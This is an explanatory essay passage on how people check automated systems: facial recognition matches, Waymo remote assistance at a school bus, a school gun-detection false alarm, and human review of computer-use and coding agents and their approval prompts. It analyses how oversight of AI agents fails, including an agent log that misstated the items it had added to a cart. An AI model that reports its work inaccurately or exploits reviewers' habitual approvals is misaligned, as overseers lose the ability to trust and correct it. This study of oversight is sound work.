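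The software also gives officers more false matches to reject for some groups than for others. Home Office research found that, at certain settings, the false positive rate was 5.5% for black faces, 4.0% for Asian faces and 0.04% for white faces. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to keep using a biased system because a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. A search that returns more suspects depends more on people to reject the wrong ones, a task that passport staff did badly.

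One arrest isn't enough to estimate how often this check fails in a system that runs about 25,000 searches a month. But the police inspectorate for England and Wales found a wider problem in November 2026. Some investigators didn't know that a match was only a lead and required further enquiries, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which recounts the Guardian's coverage. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on matches and took inappropriate action. Inspectors also found that users had submitted blurred pictures and pictures with several faces.

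### A "93% match" in Florida

Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber from Fort Myers, is suing over his arrest for a crime in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) is representing him. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) makes these allegations:

1. In November 2023, a man tried to persuade a child to leave a McDonald's with him. An officer used a phone to photograph the security footage on a computer screen.
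2. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a face recognition search with these or similar pictures. He told the investigating officer that it had found "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon, but not how many other candidates it had returned.
3. The investigating officer phoned Dillon and said that he had compared Dillon's mugshot with the footage and was convinced. Dillon replied that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose.
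4. Another officer showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, who knew the man as a regular customer. She said she was 100% sure that he was Dillon.
5. A search of number-plate cameras found neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the day of the crime, the day before or the day after.
6. The investigating officer left the phone call, the plate search and the distance out of his application for an arrest warrant, which a judge signed.

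Police arrested Dillon in August 2024, and he spent a night in jail. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the FACES face database used by many Florida police agencies, was a defendant in the original suit, but the amended complaint no longer names it. Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest* quotes the office's response, in which it calls the case "a people problem" and blames the Jacksonville Beach officer alone for deciding he had grounds for an arrest. The office says that the search results are never "matches" and that its agreement with the officer's department required officers to be trained before using the system.

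The software may well have worked as designed, since a search will return lookalikes when the right person isn't in the database. But a colleague gave the investigating officer a similarity score of 93%, which is easy to misread as the probability that two pictures show the same person. The score measures how close two sets of numbers are, so the top candidate can score 93% even when there is no chance of a true match.

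The manager's identification depended on the same resemblance as the face recognition match, so it was not separate evidence. The search had returned Dillon because he looked like the man in the footage. Police then chose the other five photographs for their resemblance to Dillon, so he was probably the closest match to the man she remembered.

Some invented figures show how much this weakens her identification. Suppose she would pick the suspect 60% of the time if he were guilty, and 10% of the time if he were an innocent man police had found by other means. Her choice would then be six times as likely if he were guilty, which would raise a 50% chance of guilt to 86%. If she would pick an innocent lookalike 40% of the time, her choice would be only 1.5 times as likely if he were guilty, and would raise that 50% chance to only 60%.

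According to the complaint, a witness picked the lookalike from a photo lineup in more than half of the 15 known US wrongful arrests that followed a false match. Detroit and Indiana now forbid police to make an arrest based only on a match and a photo lineup. The complaint also states that professional examiners have an average error rate of about 30% on simulated searches. That is the error rate of the seven Australian examiners, who had 18 seconds per list, so it is a poor guide to how they would do with more time.

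In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a similar suit over the arrest of Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports the judge's view that the US constitution forbids arrests based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI". According to the complaint against the detective, his department's policy already limited face recognition to providing leads. That rule doesn't help much if officers can satisfy it by looking at the same face again.

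### Alerts in the street

Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of people the police are looking for, and alerts officers only when a similarity score passes a set threshold. The officers can compare the two pictures, then approach the person and ask for a name or identity documents, which gives them evidence that doesn't depend on the face.

The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, made 962 arrests after live facial recognition deployments between September 2024 and September 2025. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that the system falsely flagged ten people in that period, eight of them black, and that the force arrested none of them. Officers didn't stop four of the ten and spoke to the other six for under five minutes.

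If officers let those four people pass because the pictures didn't match, their visual check caught 40% of the ten false alerts, and talking to people caught the rest. But officers may have lost some of the four in the crowd. With only ten cases, the underlying rate for the visual check could also plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 69%.

It is harder to find out how often officers reject a correct alert. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists the results of each deployment. The first four that year scanned about 61,000 faces against a watchlist of nearly 17,000 people and produced 33 alerts, all of which the force counts as true. Fifteen led to arrests, four to some other outcome and 14 to no action. "No action" could mean that an officer wrongly dismissed the match, the person had disappeared, or there was no reason to detain them. The table doesn't distinguish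 these, so we can't calculate a false correction rate from it.

That rate matters because so few alerts are false. The local news site South East Londoner reports a false alert rate of 0.56% for 2025, down from 87.5% in 2020. If the visual check catches 40% of false alerts, it reduces total wrong decisions only if officers dismiss fewer than about one in 440 correct alerts. Police might reasonably accept more dismissals than that to avoid stopping innocent people, but they would need to know how many correct alerts they were dismissing.

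The share of alerts that are false also depends on how many wanted people walk past the cameras. The campaign group Big Brother Watch reports in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) that the British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces and got one alert, which was false. The share of false alerts was therefore 100%, although the system wrongly flagged only one of the faces it scanned.

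Talking to the person corrects a false match only if officers believe the evidence that person gives them. South East Londoner reports that officers held Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist, for 30 minutes after a false alert, although he showed them several identity documents. They demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him. The Metropolitan Police, which has since won a court case over its use of the technology, says that the technology "never replaces professional judgement" and that trained officers decide what to do about each alert.

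### Two checkers under the AI Act

Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, no one may act on an identification from a *remote biometric identification* system until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. These systems identify people without their active involvement, typically from a distance, by comparing them with a database.

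The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a passport gate. It also exempts law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum uses where two checks would be disproportionate under EU or national law. This exemption could cover many of the searches that lead to arrests. Under the original Act, these obligations were to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the start to December 2027.

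Article 14 also sets a requirement about automation bias, the only psychological bias the Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the provider has to make awareness of the bias possible, even though the bias arises in the organisation that uses the system, which chooses the checkers and arranges their work. In the Florida complaint, for example, a warning on the search screen might have reached the sergeant, but the investigating officer worked from the sergeant's message.

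A second check catches fewer errors than it would if the two checkers' errors were independent because, as with the emissions tables, people tend to make the same mistakes on the hardest items. Sydney passport officers accepted 14% of impostors' photographs, so two officers with independent errors would both accept the same one only 2% of the time. Suppose instead, as a hypothetical split that gives the same 14% overall, that 80% of false matches are easy and each checker accepts 5% of those, while 20% are close lookalikes and each checker accepts half. Even if the checkers' errors were independent within each group, both would accept about 5% of all false matches.

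| | One checker accepts | Both checkers accept |
|---|---|---|
| Easy false matches | 5% | 0.25% |
| Close lookalikes | 50% | 25% |
| All false matches | 14% | 5.2% |

Even if they never spoke to each other, two checkers would both accept 5.2% of false matches, over two and a half times the figure you get by multiplying their individual error rates. A search makes this worse because it selects close lookalikes. If every false match were a close lookalike, both checkers would accept 25% of them. Requiring both to agree also loses more correct matches. If each checker wrongly rejects 6% of correct matches, as the Sydney officers did, the two could reject nearly 12% between them.

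The checkers' errors become more alike if both know what the software concluded, or if the second knows what the first decided. Howard and colleagues found that a person's verdict shifts judgements as much as a computer's. The word "separately" in the Act suggests that the second checker shouldn't just countersign the first one's decision, but it doesn't clearly require hiding the software's score. A force that wanted more independent checks could give both people the pictures without a score or ranking, include some pairs known not to match, and record each person's answer before they saw the other's.

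Combining different kinds of checker also makes their errors less alike. Jonathon Phillips and colleagues found in 2018 that averaging a forensic examiner's ratings with those of the best algorithm they tested was more accurate than averaging two examiners' ratings. That advantage would be smaller for a candidate list, because the algorithm that made the list has already rated those faces as similar. A different algorithm might help, unless it also gave the same lookalikes high scores.

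Evidence that doesn't come from the face is better still. According to the complaint, two officers and the restaurant's manager had all endorsed the match to Dillon, so a rule that only required several people to agree might have been met. The number-plate search and the distance from his home were evidence against the match. Choudhury offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary, which police could have looked into before arresting him.

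Checking the pictures a second time takes little work in comparison. Rechecking all 25,000 monthly searches of the British police database would take 125 hours at 18 seconds each. A careful ten-minute comparison of each would take about 4,200 hours, but the European rule requires the second check only for identifications that somebody intends to act on.

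## A robotaxi at a school bus and a gun alarm at a school

In January 2026, a driverless taxi in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus, then drove past it after a person gave a wrong answer to the taxi's query about the bus. Three months earlier, in Baltimore County, Maryland, safety staff reviewed a gun alert from a school's cameras and correctly cancelled it as false, but this didn't stop the people already responding to the alert, and police handcuffed a student.

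### How a driverless car asks for help

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, runs driverless taxis. When the software meets an ambiguous situation, it can send a question to a *remote assistance* agent, a person in an operations centre who supplies information or advice but doesn't drive the car. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a question about which lane a set of oddly placed traffic cones closes. The agent can watch live video from the car's outside cameras, rewind it, and look at a 3D picture of what the software has detected. The video gives the agent independent evidence, but any object the software has missed will also be missing from the 3D picture.

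In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote agents, and his office published the replies in one file. The file opens with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), from a driverless truck company, and includes a letter from Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations. McNamara writes that each request goes to an available agent certified for that kind of question. The agent answers and returns to the pool, and the software decides whether to use the answer. This is a confirmation step, since agents don't watch any car continuously. According to McNamara, cars sometimes send requests even when they could confidently proceed, and they resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers.

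He writes that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, but doesn't give a number. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median transmission delay of about 150 milliseconds each way for US centres and 250 for those abroad. Most of the wait must therefore be the time it takes to assign the request and for the agent to look and respond.

About 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of over 3,000 cars. That is about one agent for every 43 cars, although some cars will be parked or charging, and Waymo treats the working ratio as confidential. Trips are a better measure of the load. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, and the cars complete over 400,000 trips a week. That is at most 1.8 minutes of agent time per trip, including time spent waiting for requests. Some of the agents also deal with collisions and the police.

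May Mobility's agents can approve driving choices that the vehicle proposes, which is closer to confirming an action than confirming what the vehicle perceives. Tesla's agents can take over and drive at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on the companies' replies. All seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their agents step in.

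### The stop on East Oltorf Street

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the Austin incident partly from video. Its preliminary account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing, and it had extended two stop arms on the driver's side. Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

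An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle overtook the Waymo on its right and passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. A vehicle behind it followed, and nobody crashed.

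The Waymo was one of six vehicles that passed the bus illegally. The other five were ordinary passenger vehicles, presumably driven by people, and the Waymo had behaved better than any of them until it received the answer.

### What the car and the agent saw

The NTSB's account doesn't include how the car's software interpreted the bus. The software may have detected the flashing lights and stopped for them, or it may have stopped as a precaution because its detection was uncertain. The car's question doesn't prove that the software was uncertain, since Waymo's cars sometimes send questions when the software's confidence is already high.

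The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the passing vehicles prompted the question. The NTSB gives the same order of events but doesn't state that one caused the other. If Reuters is right, the software may have treated other drivers' illegal passing as evidence that the signals were off, which would have added to its uncertainty.

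It is also unclear why the agent said "No". The vehicles in the lane between the car and the bus may have briefly blocked the camera's view, or the agent may have relied on the 3D picture or answered too quickly. The wording could also have contributed, because "Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions, and "No" could mean that the vehicle isn't a school bus or that its signals are off. Asking separately about the bus, the lights and the stop arms would take a few seconds longer but make the agent look for each one.

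Markey's office asks whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection delivered outdated pictures, but neither is likely to explain the agent's answer. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines with local licences, but this one was in Michigan, and Waymo requires all agents to hold a valid licence. The bus was standing still with its arms out from before the car sent its question until after the agent answered, so a picture a quarter of a second old, or even several seconds old, would have shown much the same scene.

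### How an answer can undo a safe default

A *safe default* is what a system does while it waits for an answer, or if none comes. Interiano says an Aurora truck that gets no response to its request should make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's cars look for a place to pull over if they lose their connection. For a car facing a school bus, the safe default is to stay where it is.

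Once the car had stopped, a wrong "yes" would have kept it waiting unnecessarily, while a wrong "no" could send it past children crossing the road. As an invented example, suppose cars stop and ask about 1,000 school buses, 900 of which have their signals on, and agents answer wrongly 1% of the time.

| | Needless waits | Illegal passes |
|---|---|---|
| Cars stay stopped until the bus moves or its signals go off | 100 | 0 |
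| Cars do what the agent answers | 1 | 9 |

Agents who are 99% accurate would free 99 cars from a needless wait, but their false corrections would send nine cars past a bus illegally. If each needless wait lasts 30 seconds, the check saves five and a half minutes of waiting per illegal pass.

The remedy is to demand more evidence for "no" than for "yes". A car could stay put unless the agent says "no" and the car's cameras also detect no red lights or stop arm. A second agent could confirm each "no", although both might make the same mistake if a passing van blocked the view. Agents also need a "can't tell" button that leaves the car stationary.

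All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The Austin incident casts doubt on this, as his office argues, but the assurance may also be narrower than it sounds. McNamara writes that the software can reject any suggestion and that Waymo designed it to refuse unsafe *paths*. The car's sensors can check whether a suggested path is clear by detecting a cyclist or a child in it. They are less help against a false statement about the signals if the software couldn't reliably interpret those signals in the first place. The software could correctly predict that the car wouldn't hit anyone, and the car could still break the law that protects a child who hasn't stepped out yet.

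An earlier software fault had overridden the same default without human involvement. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes a software release that reached most of the fleet in September 2025. Some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus drove on because the software classified them as being in the bus's way. Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November, eight weeks before the incident on East Oltorf Street.

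After the fix, the software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for a bus with flashing lights or an extended stop arm. But that rule applies only when the software classifies the signals as active. If the agent's "No" replaced that classification, the car could have followed the corrected rule and still passed the bus.

Because of the earlier fault, we also can't assume the car would have stayed stopped if nobody had answered. It might have waited for the bus to fold in its arms, or it might have made the wrong decision by itself.

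Stopping isn't always safe, either. A car that stops in a fast lane may need help to leave it. Waymo has built a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stranded car to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour, but as of February 2026, agents had used it only in training.

### The crisp packet at Kenwood High School

Omnilert sells software that searches the video from security cameras for guns. On the evening of 20 October 2025, it flagged a student outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County who was holding a bag of Doritos. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1250* collects news reports of what followed. The principal's letter to families and the company's statement to the BBC give the fullest sequence:

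1. The software detected what looked like a gun. Omnilert said that its own review team verified the image and passed it to the school district's safety team within seconds.
2. At about 7 p.m., school administrators received an alert that somebody on the grounds might have a weapon.
3. The district's safety department reviewed the alert, confirmed that there was no weapon and cancelled it.
4. The principal, who hadn't realised that the alert was cancelled, reported it to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school.
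5. That officer asked the local precinct for support.
6. Armed police arrived, handcuffed the student and searched him. They found no weapon.

The principal's letter includes only one clock time, 7 p.m., so it doesn't show how long after the cancellation she contacted the officer. The student told reporters that police came about 20 minutes after he finished the crisps. If so, there was probably time to call them off after the safety department made its decision.

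Two groups of people had looked at the image before police set out. By these accounts, Omnilert's reviewers let the false detection through, and the district's safety staff caught it. Police then searched a student at gunpoint, frightening the student and confirming what the safety staff had already established.

Some retellings leave out the people involved. A Guardian report in the database opens with the AI system itself calling the police, but in the principal's account, she and the school's officer passed the alarm on. The difference affects the remedy, because a more accurate detector would reduce false alerts but wouldn't help a principal learn that staff had cancelled one.

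Omnilert said it regretted the incident but that the process had "functioned as intended" by prioritising safety through rapid human verification. The district's superintendent, Myriam Rogers, said the program had raised an alert for people to examine, as it was supposed to. These statements are defensible descriptions of the software and the safety department's review, but not of the whole process, which is meant to send armed police only when there may be a gun.

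### Getting the verdict to the person who acts

A check works only if the person who would act on the alert learns the result first. Suppose safety staff correctly cancel 95% of false gun alerts, but only 80% of the cancellations reach the principal in time (both figures are invented). Of 100 false alerts, staff would miss five, and another 19 cancellations would arrive too late or go unnoticed. The principal would respond to 24 false alerts, so the effective detection rate would be 76%, although an audit of the staff's decisions alone would show 95%.

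The cancellation of a gun alert might go unnoticed. The alert prompts people to act urgently, and the cancellation may only change a status in a system they have stopped looking at. A principal who has just read that a student may be armed is more likely to make a phone call than to refresh the screen.

At Kenwood, the alert reached both the principal and the people whose job was to verify it, so she could act before she knew their decision. The Austin car didn't have this problem, because its query went to one agent and the reply came back to the car.

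One solution is to hold the alert until the safety staff have checked it. That prevents this kind of mistake, but it delays the response to a real gun by the length of the check, or much longer if nobody is at the desk. Unlike a car that has stopped for a bus, a school has no safe default, because waiting could lead to deaths if the gun is real, and sending armed officers to a teenager with a snack is dangerous.

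A compromise would be to send the alert to everyone at once, marked as unverified. The principal could then clear the area while the safety department alone decides whether to call the police. If the department cancels the alert, it should phone the principal and the school's officer until both acknowledge the cancellation, and also tell any officers already on their way. The extra calls would take perhaps a minute or two per false alert.

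### What changed afterwards

Most of the changes Waymo has described came before the January incident. It installed the software fix in November and, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), collected data on the Austin district's buses in December, apparently to help its cars recognise them. McNamara told Markey that agents who make a mistake immediately lose their certification and need remedial training before they return. This may help an individual agent do better, but it doesn't change the question agents are asked or what the car does with a "no". It could also make agents less willing to admit errors nobody else has noticed.

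Markey had also asked each company to describe any crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Waymo declined in its letter of 17 February, citing confidentiality. The NTSB published its account of the Austin incident two weeks later.

In November 2025, the school district asked Waymo to stop operating while students were arriving and leaving, and Waymo refused. A district official told The Texas Tribune that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". Education Week (2026) reports that the district repeated its request in January, after further violations. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks what criteria a company should use for standing down after its cars have repeatedly broken a traffic law. Pausing at those times would have lost Waymo some business, but it wouldn't have depended on software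 or agents recognising a school bus.

The NTSB is examining another Austin passing, on 25 March, according to Audacy. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA began investigating in November 2026 whether Waymo's fix was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a ticket.

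In Baltimore County, council members called on the schools and the police to review the detection system, and the AI Incident Database records an official review of school security procedures. The procedures are the right thing to review, because the mistake happened after the software and the safety staff had finished their work. The database also lists a second reported false alert, at Parkville High School in November 2025, which led staff to move students, so the district evidently kept using the software after the Kenwood incident.

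### Why two incidents don't give a rate

The Austin incident shows that an agent can give a wrong answer and that a car can act on it, but not how often either happens. One wrong answer in 100 questions about school buses would be a far worse record than one in 100,000, and Waymo hasn't released the number of questions. In January 2026, the company said its cars safely navigate thousands of school bus encounters a week, but that figure doesn't show how many involved an agent.

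The known cases are also a skewed sample. Austin's buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing them, so an agent's wrong "no" can lead to a video, a ticket and a federal investigation. If the agent wrongly says "yes", the car waits for a few seconds and the error goes unreported. A gun alert that safety staff cancel in time rarely makes the news.

NHTSA has said that most incidents came after the fix, but that is weak evidence about the rate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the total count is confidential. Waymo's driving also increased, from about two million miles a week when NHTSA opened its first investigation in October 2025 to over four million by February 2026. If the count covered nine weeks before the fix, at two million miles a week, and 39 school weeks after it, at four million, Waymo would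 have driven nearly nine times as far after the fix as before it. A bare majority of later incidents would then be compatible with a fall of almost 90% in the rate per mile. A larger majority or a shorter period after the fix would mean less improvement, or none. NHTSA has good reason to investigate either way, because the fix was supposed to end the behaviour it addressed. The agency hasn't said how many of the later incidents involved a wrong answer from an agent.

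Waymo could probably estimate its agents' error rate now, because it logs every interaction, checks a sample of them and scores agents on correctness as well as speed. An auditor could draw school bus questions at random from the log and compare each answer with the recorded video. As with the receipts, about 3,000 answers without a mistake would show that the error rate is below one in a thousand. If the sample contained one mistake, the auditor would need about 4,700 answers to show the same thing.

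## Reviewing the steps of AI agents that read screens

The Austin robotaxi asked a person one question about one scene. A *computer-use agent*, an AI system that operates a web browser or other software for a user, may interpret dozens of screens during a task. Nobody would want to confirm every interpretation, so designers have to decide which steps to show people and when.

### How one misreading travels

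A computer-use agent repeatedly reads the current page, infers what is there, chooses an action such as a click, and then reads the resulting page. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* that some agents interpret screenshots while others parse the page's code. Either kind may overlook a small opt-out link that a person would notice. In one of their examples, an agent agreed to personalised advertising because it mistook a trick question for a required step in subscribing to something else.

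Later steps build on earlier readings. Suppose an agent comparing an aquarium's annual passes with daily tickets reads the price of a child's ticket as $20 when it is $25. Its total for the child's four visits will be $20 too low, even if it makes no other mistakes. Small error rates also add up. If an agent reads each screen correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will read 20 screens in a row correctly only 82% of the time.

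Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to trace the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. Most errors were bad decisions or invented facts, not misreadings. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median delay before it became visible was two-thirds of the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. The sample included only failures, so the study can't show how often agents notice such evidence and recover.

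A correct reading can also go out of date. In one test in *EnvOS* (2026), a value changed without notice while Claude Opus 5 was working. The agent failed all ten runs in which it didn't see the value again, and succeeded in all ten when the final review page showed the current value. Showing the live value just before the agent commits is a simple fix and would help a human approver too.

### What a person can check, and when

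*Action approval* is a confirmation step in which the agent waits for permission before a risky action, such as a payment. It comes early enough to prevent harm, but reading a price isn't a risky action, so the aquarium error would trigger no prompt. Approving the agent's plan wouldn't catch the error either, because "find the prices, multiply, compare" is a good plan. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of one action.

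A person can also review the *trace* afterwards. This is the agent's record of its steps, usually text descriptions with screenshots. It contains the misread price, along with everything else the agent looked at.

A shorter alternative is a list of the assumptions behind the answer, such as "the visitors do not live in Washington State". The reviewer can then judge each assumption without retracing the agent's run, but this works only if the agent has listed the assumption that matters.

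People can also monitor the agent live and take over when it goes wrong. Tang and colleagues found that live supervision helped agents avoid deceptive page designs but narrowed people's attention and added to their mental load.

### Missing errors in a long trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check Magentic-UI, a computer-use agent. Each study involved 12 employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents.

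In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and had the standard trace to help them check the results. The final result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, 5 of 10 attempts to collect tuna recipes, and 10 of 12 attempts at the aquarium question. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of those three got the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which recorded three items added to the cart, but the cart contained two.

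Agents have improved since then, so these failures are weak evidence of how often a current agent would go wrong. They are better evidence about the trace, which participants found long and repetitive.

The second study tested three shorter summaries on finished tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A "citation" summary explained the answer in a paragraph, with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed the task's requirements, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and then the agent's assumptions. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

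| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Right answers not accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 1 of 12 | 6.5 min |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 2 of 12 | 6.5 min |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 0 of 12 | 8.7 min |

Participants did best with the specification but took longest with it. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. Participants' explanations are more informative. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart showed little else. An agent can follow a sensible sequence of steps and still carry out one of them incorrectly.

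### A faster check that caught no more errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the requirements and assumptions to the full trace and linked each one to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the original trace and four with the new interface. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had about five minutes per answer.

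Overall accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, which is only two more correct judgements out of 48. Readers can work out where those two came from using the averages published for each kind of judgement.

| | Original trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Time taken when catching an error | 271 s | 230 s |
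| Confidence when accepting a right answer (of 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The detection rate was 54% with both interfaces, and the new interface's small gain in accuracy came from two fewer false rejections. People found errors about 40 seconds faster with the new interface, but with so few participants, the confidence interval for that difference includes zero.

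The last two rows are more worrying. With the original trace, people felt less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so low confidence was a useful warning. With the new interface, that difference disappeared.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks beside the requirements may be partly responsible. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand but based it on the agent's trace, so a requirement that the trace wrongly recorded as met still got a tick. A reviewer who counts ticks is therefore just rereading the agent's record of its own work. A tick would be better evidence if it came from a separate check of the page.

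Even the faster review takes a lot of time for each error caught when errors are rare. Participants spent an average of 221 seconds per answer with the new interface. If an agent were wrong 5% of the time and people still caught 54% of its errors, they would spend about two and a quarter hours reviewing for each error caught. Many participants did the task themselves in the browser, which is a good way to check an answer but removes the reason for having an agent.

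### Code that passes its tests

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied people supervising an agent that wrote short Python programs. The agent worked from written requirements rather than a screen, and participants had to reason about what a program would do, so this was not a perception task.

Thirty-six people completed six tasks each. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the automatic tests, and in two it had a *silent defect*, an error that the tests didn't detect. Although participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions, they fixed just 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

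In 65 of the 71 tasks, people did more than run the required tests, but often their extra checks couldn't have exposed the defect, such as when they reran the example provided. One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Testing it with a cancelled charge would seem careful but wouldn't reveal the error, whereas a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

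People produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 tasks, recognised what it meant in 30 of those, and fixed the defect in 26. They fixed two more defects without a targeted test. Better evidence would therefore have helped more than better repairs.

Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on those where they didn't. Repairing a program takes time, so this difference doesn't prove that slower checking works. The share of defects fixed rose from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their first-half results.

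A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a program that failed its tests, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

The 39% figure doesn't apply to screen reading. Success rates in this experiment ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the defect, and a wrong digit beside a screenshot is probably easier to spot than most of those defects. The way the checks failed does seem relevant, though. People accepted a sign of success that didn't test what was wrong. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) found in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that working developers also treat passing tests as a guarantee of correct code. A screenshot that matches the ticket price in the agent's answer can be just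 as misleading if the price is for the wrong day.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, traditionally asked for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. The company believes many users approve the prompts by reflex.

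A high approval rate doesn't show that people are approving commands without checking them, though they may well be. Suppose 30 of 1,000 commands ought to be refused. A perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and approves the other 97%. A reviewer who refuses 30 commands at random also approves 97%, but catches on average only about one of the dangerous ones. Anthropic says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, in which case a careful person would approve nearly all of them.

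An overall approval rate doesn't show whether people approved the right actions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions for which the right answers were known. Eleven actions were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 people who had to decide on every action allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones and 40.3% of the others.

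Their overall approval rate was about 73%, because the experiment contained so much overreach. If only one action in 100 had gone too far, the same people with the same error rates would have approved 93.6% of actions, close to Anthropic's earlier figure, while still stopping 60% of the overreach. Out of 1,000 actions, they would have stopped six that went too far and 58 that the task needed.

Some of the approvals in Yan's experiment were probably sensible. People let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight 88% of the time, although nobody had asked for the call, but let it announce the user's trip publicly only 21% of the time. They spent about eight seconds on each prompt.

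Another group set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and private data. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. They saw fewer prompts, 10.9 on average, but blocked only about 40% of the overreach.

Measuring carelessness requires planting bad requests, as airports do with pictures of weapons. Anthropic tested 1,053 paid testers this way, replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as one would expect if approval becomes habitual. But if testers who clicked quickly were also more likely to reach 50 prompts, some of the decline reflects differences between testers rather than habit.

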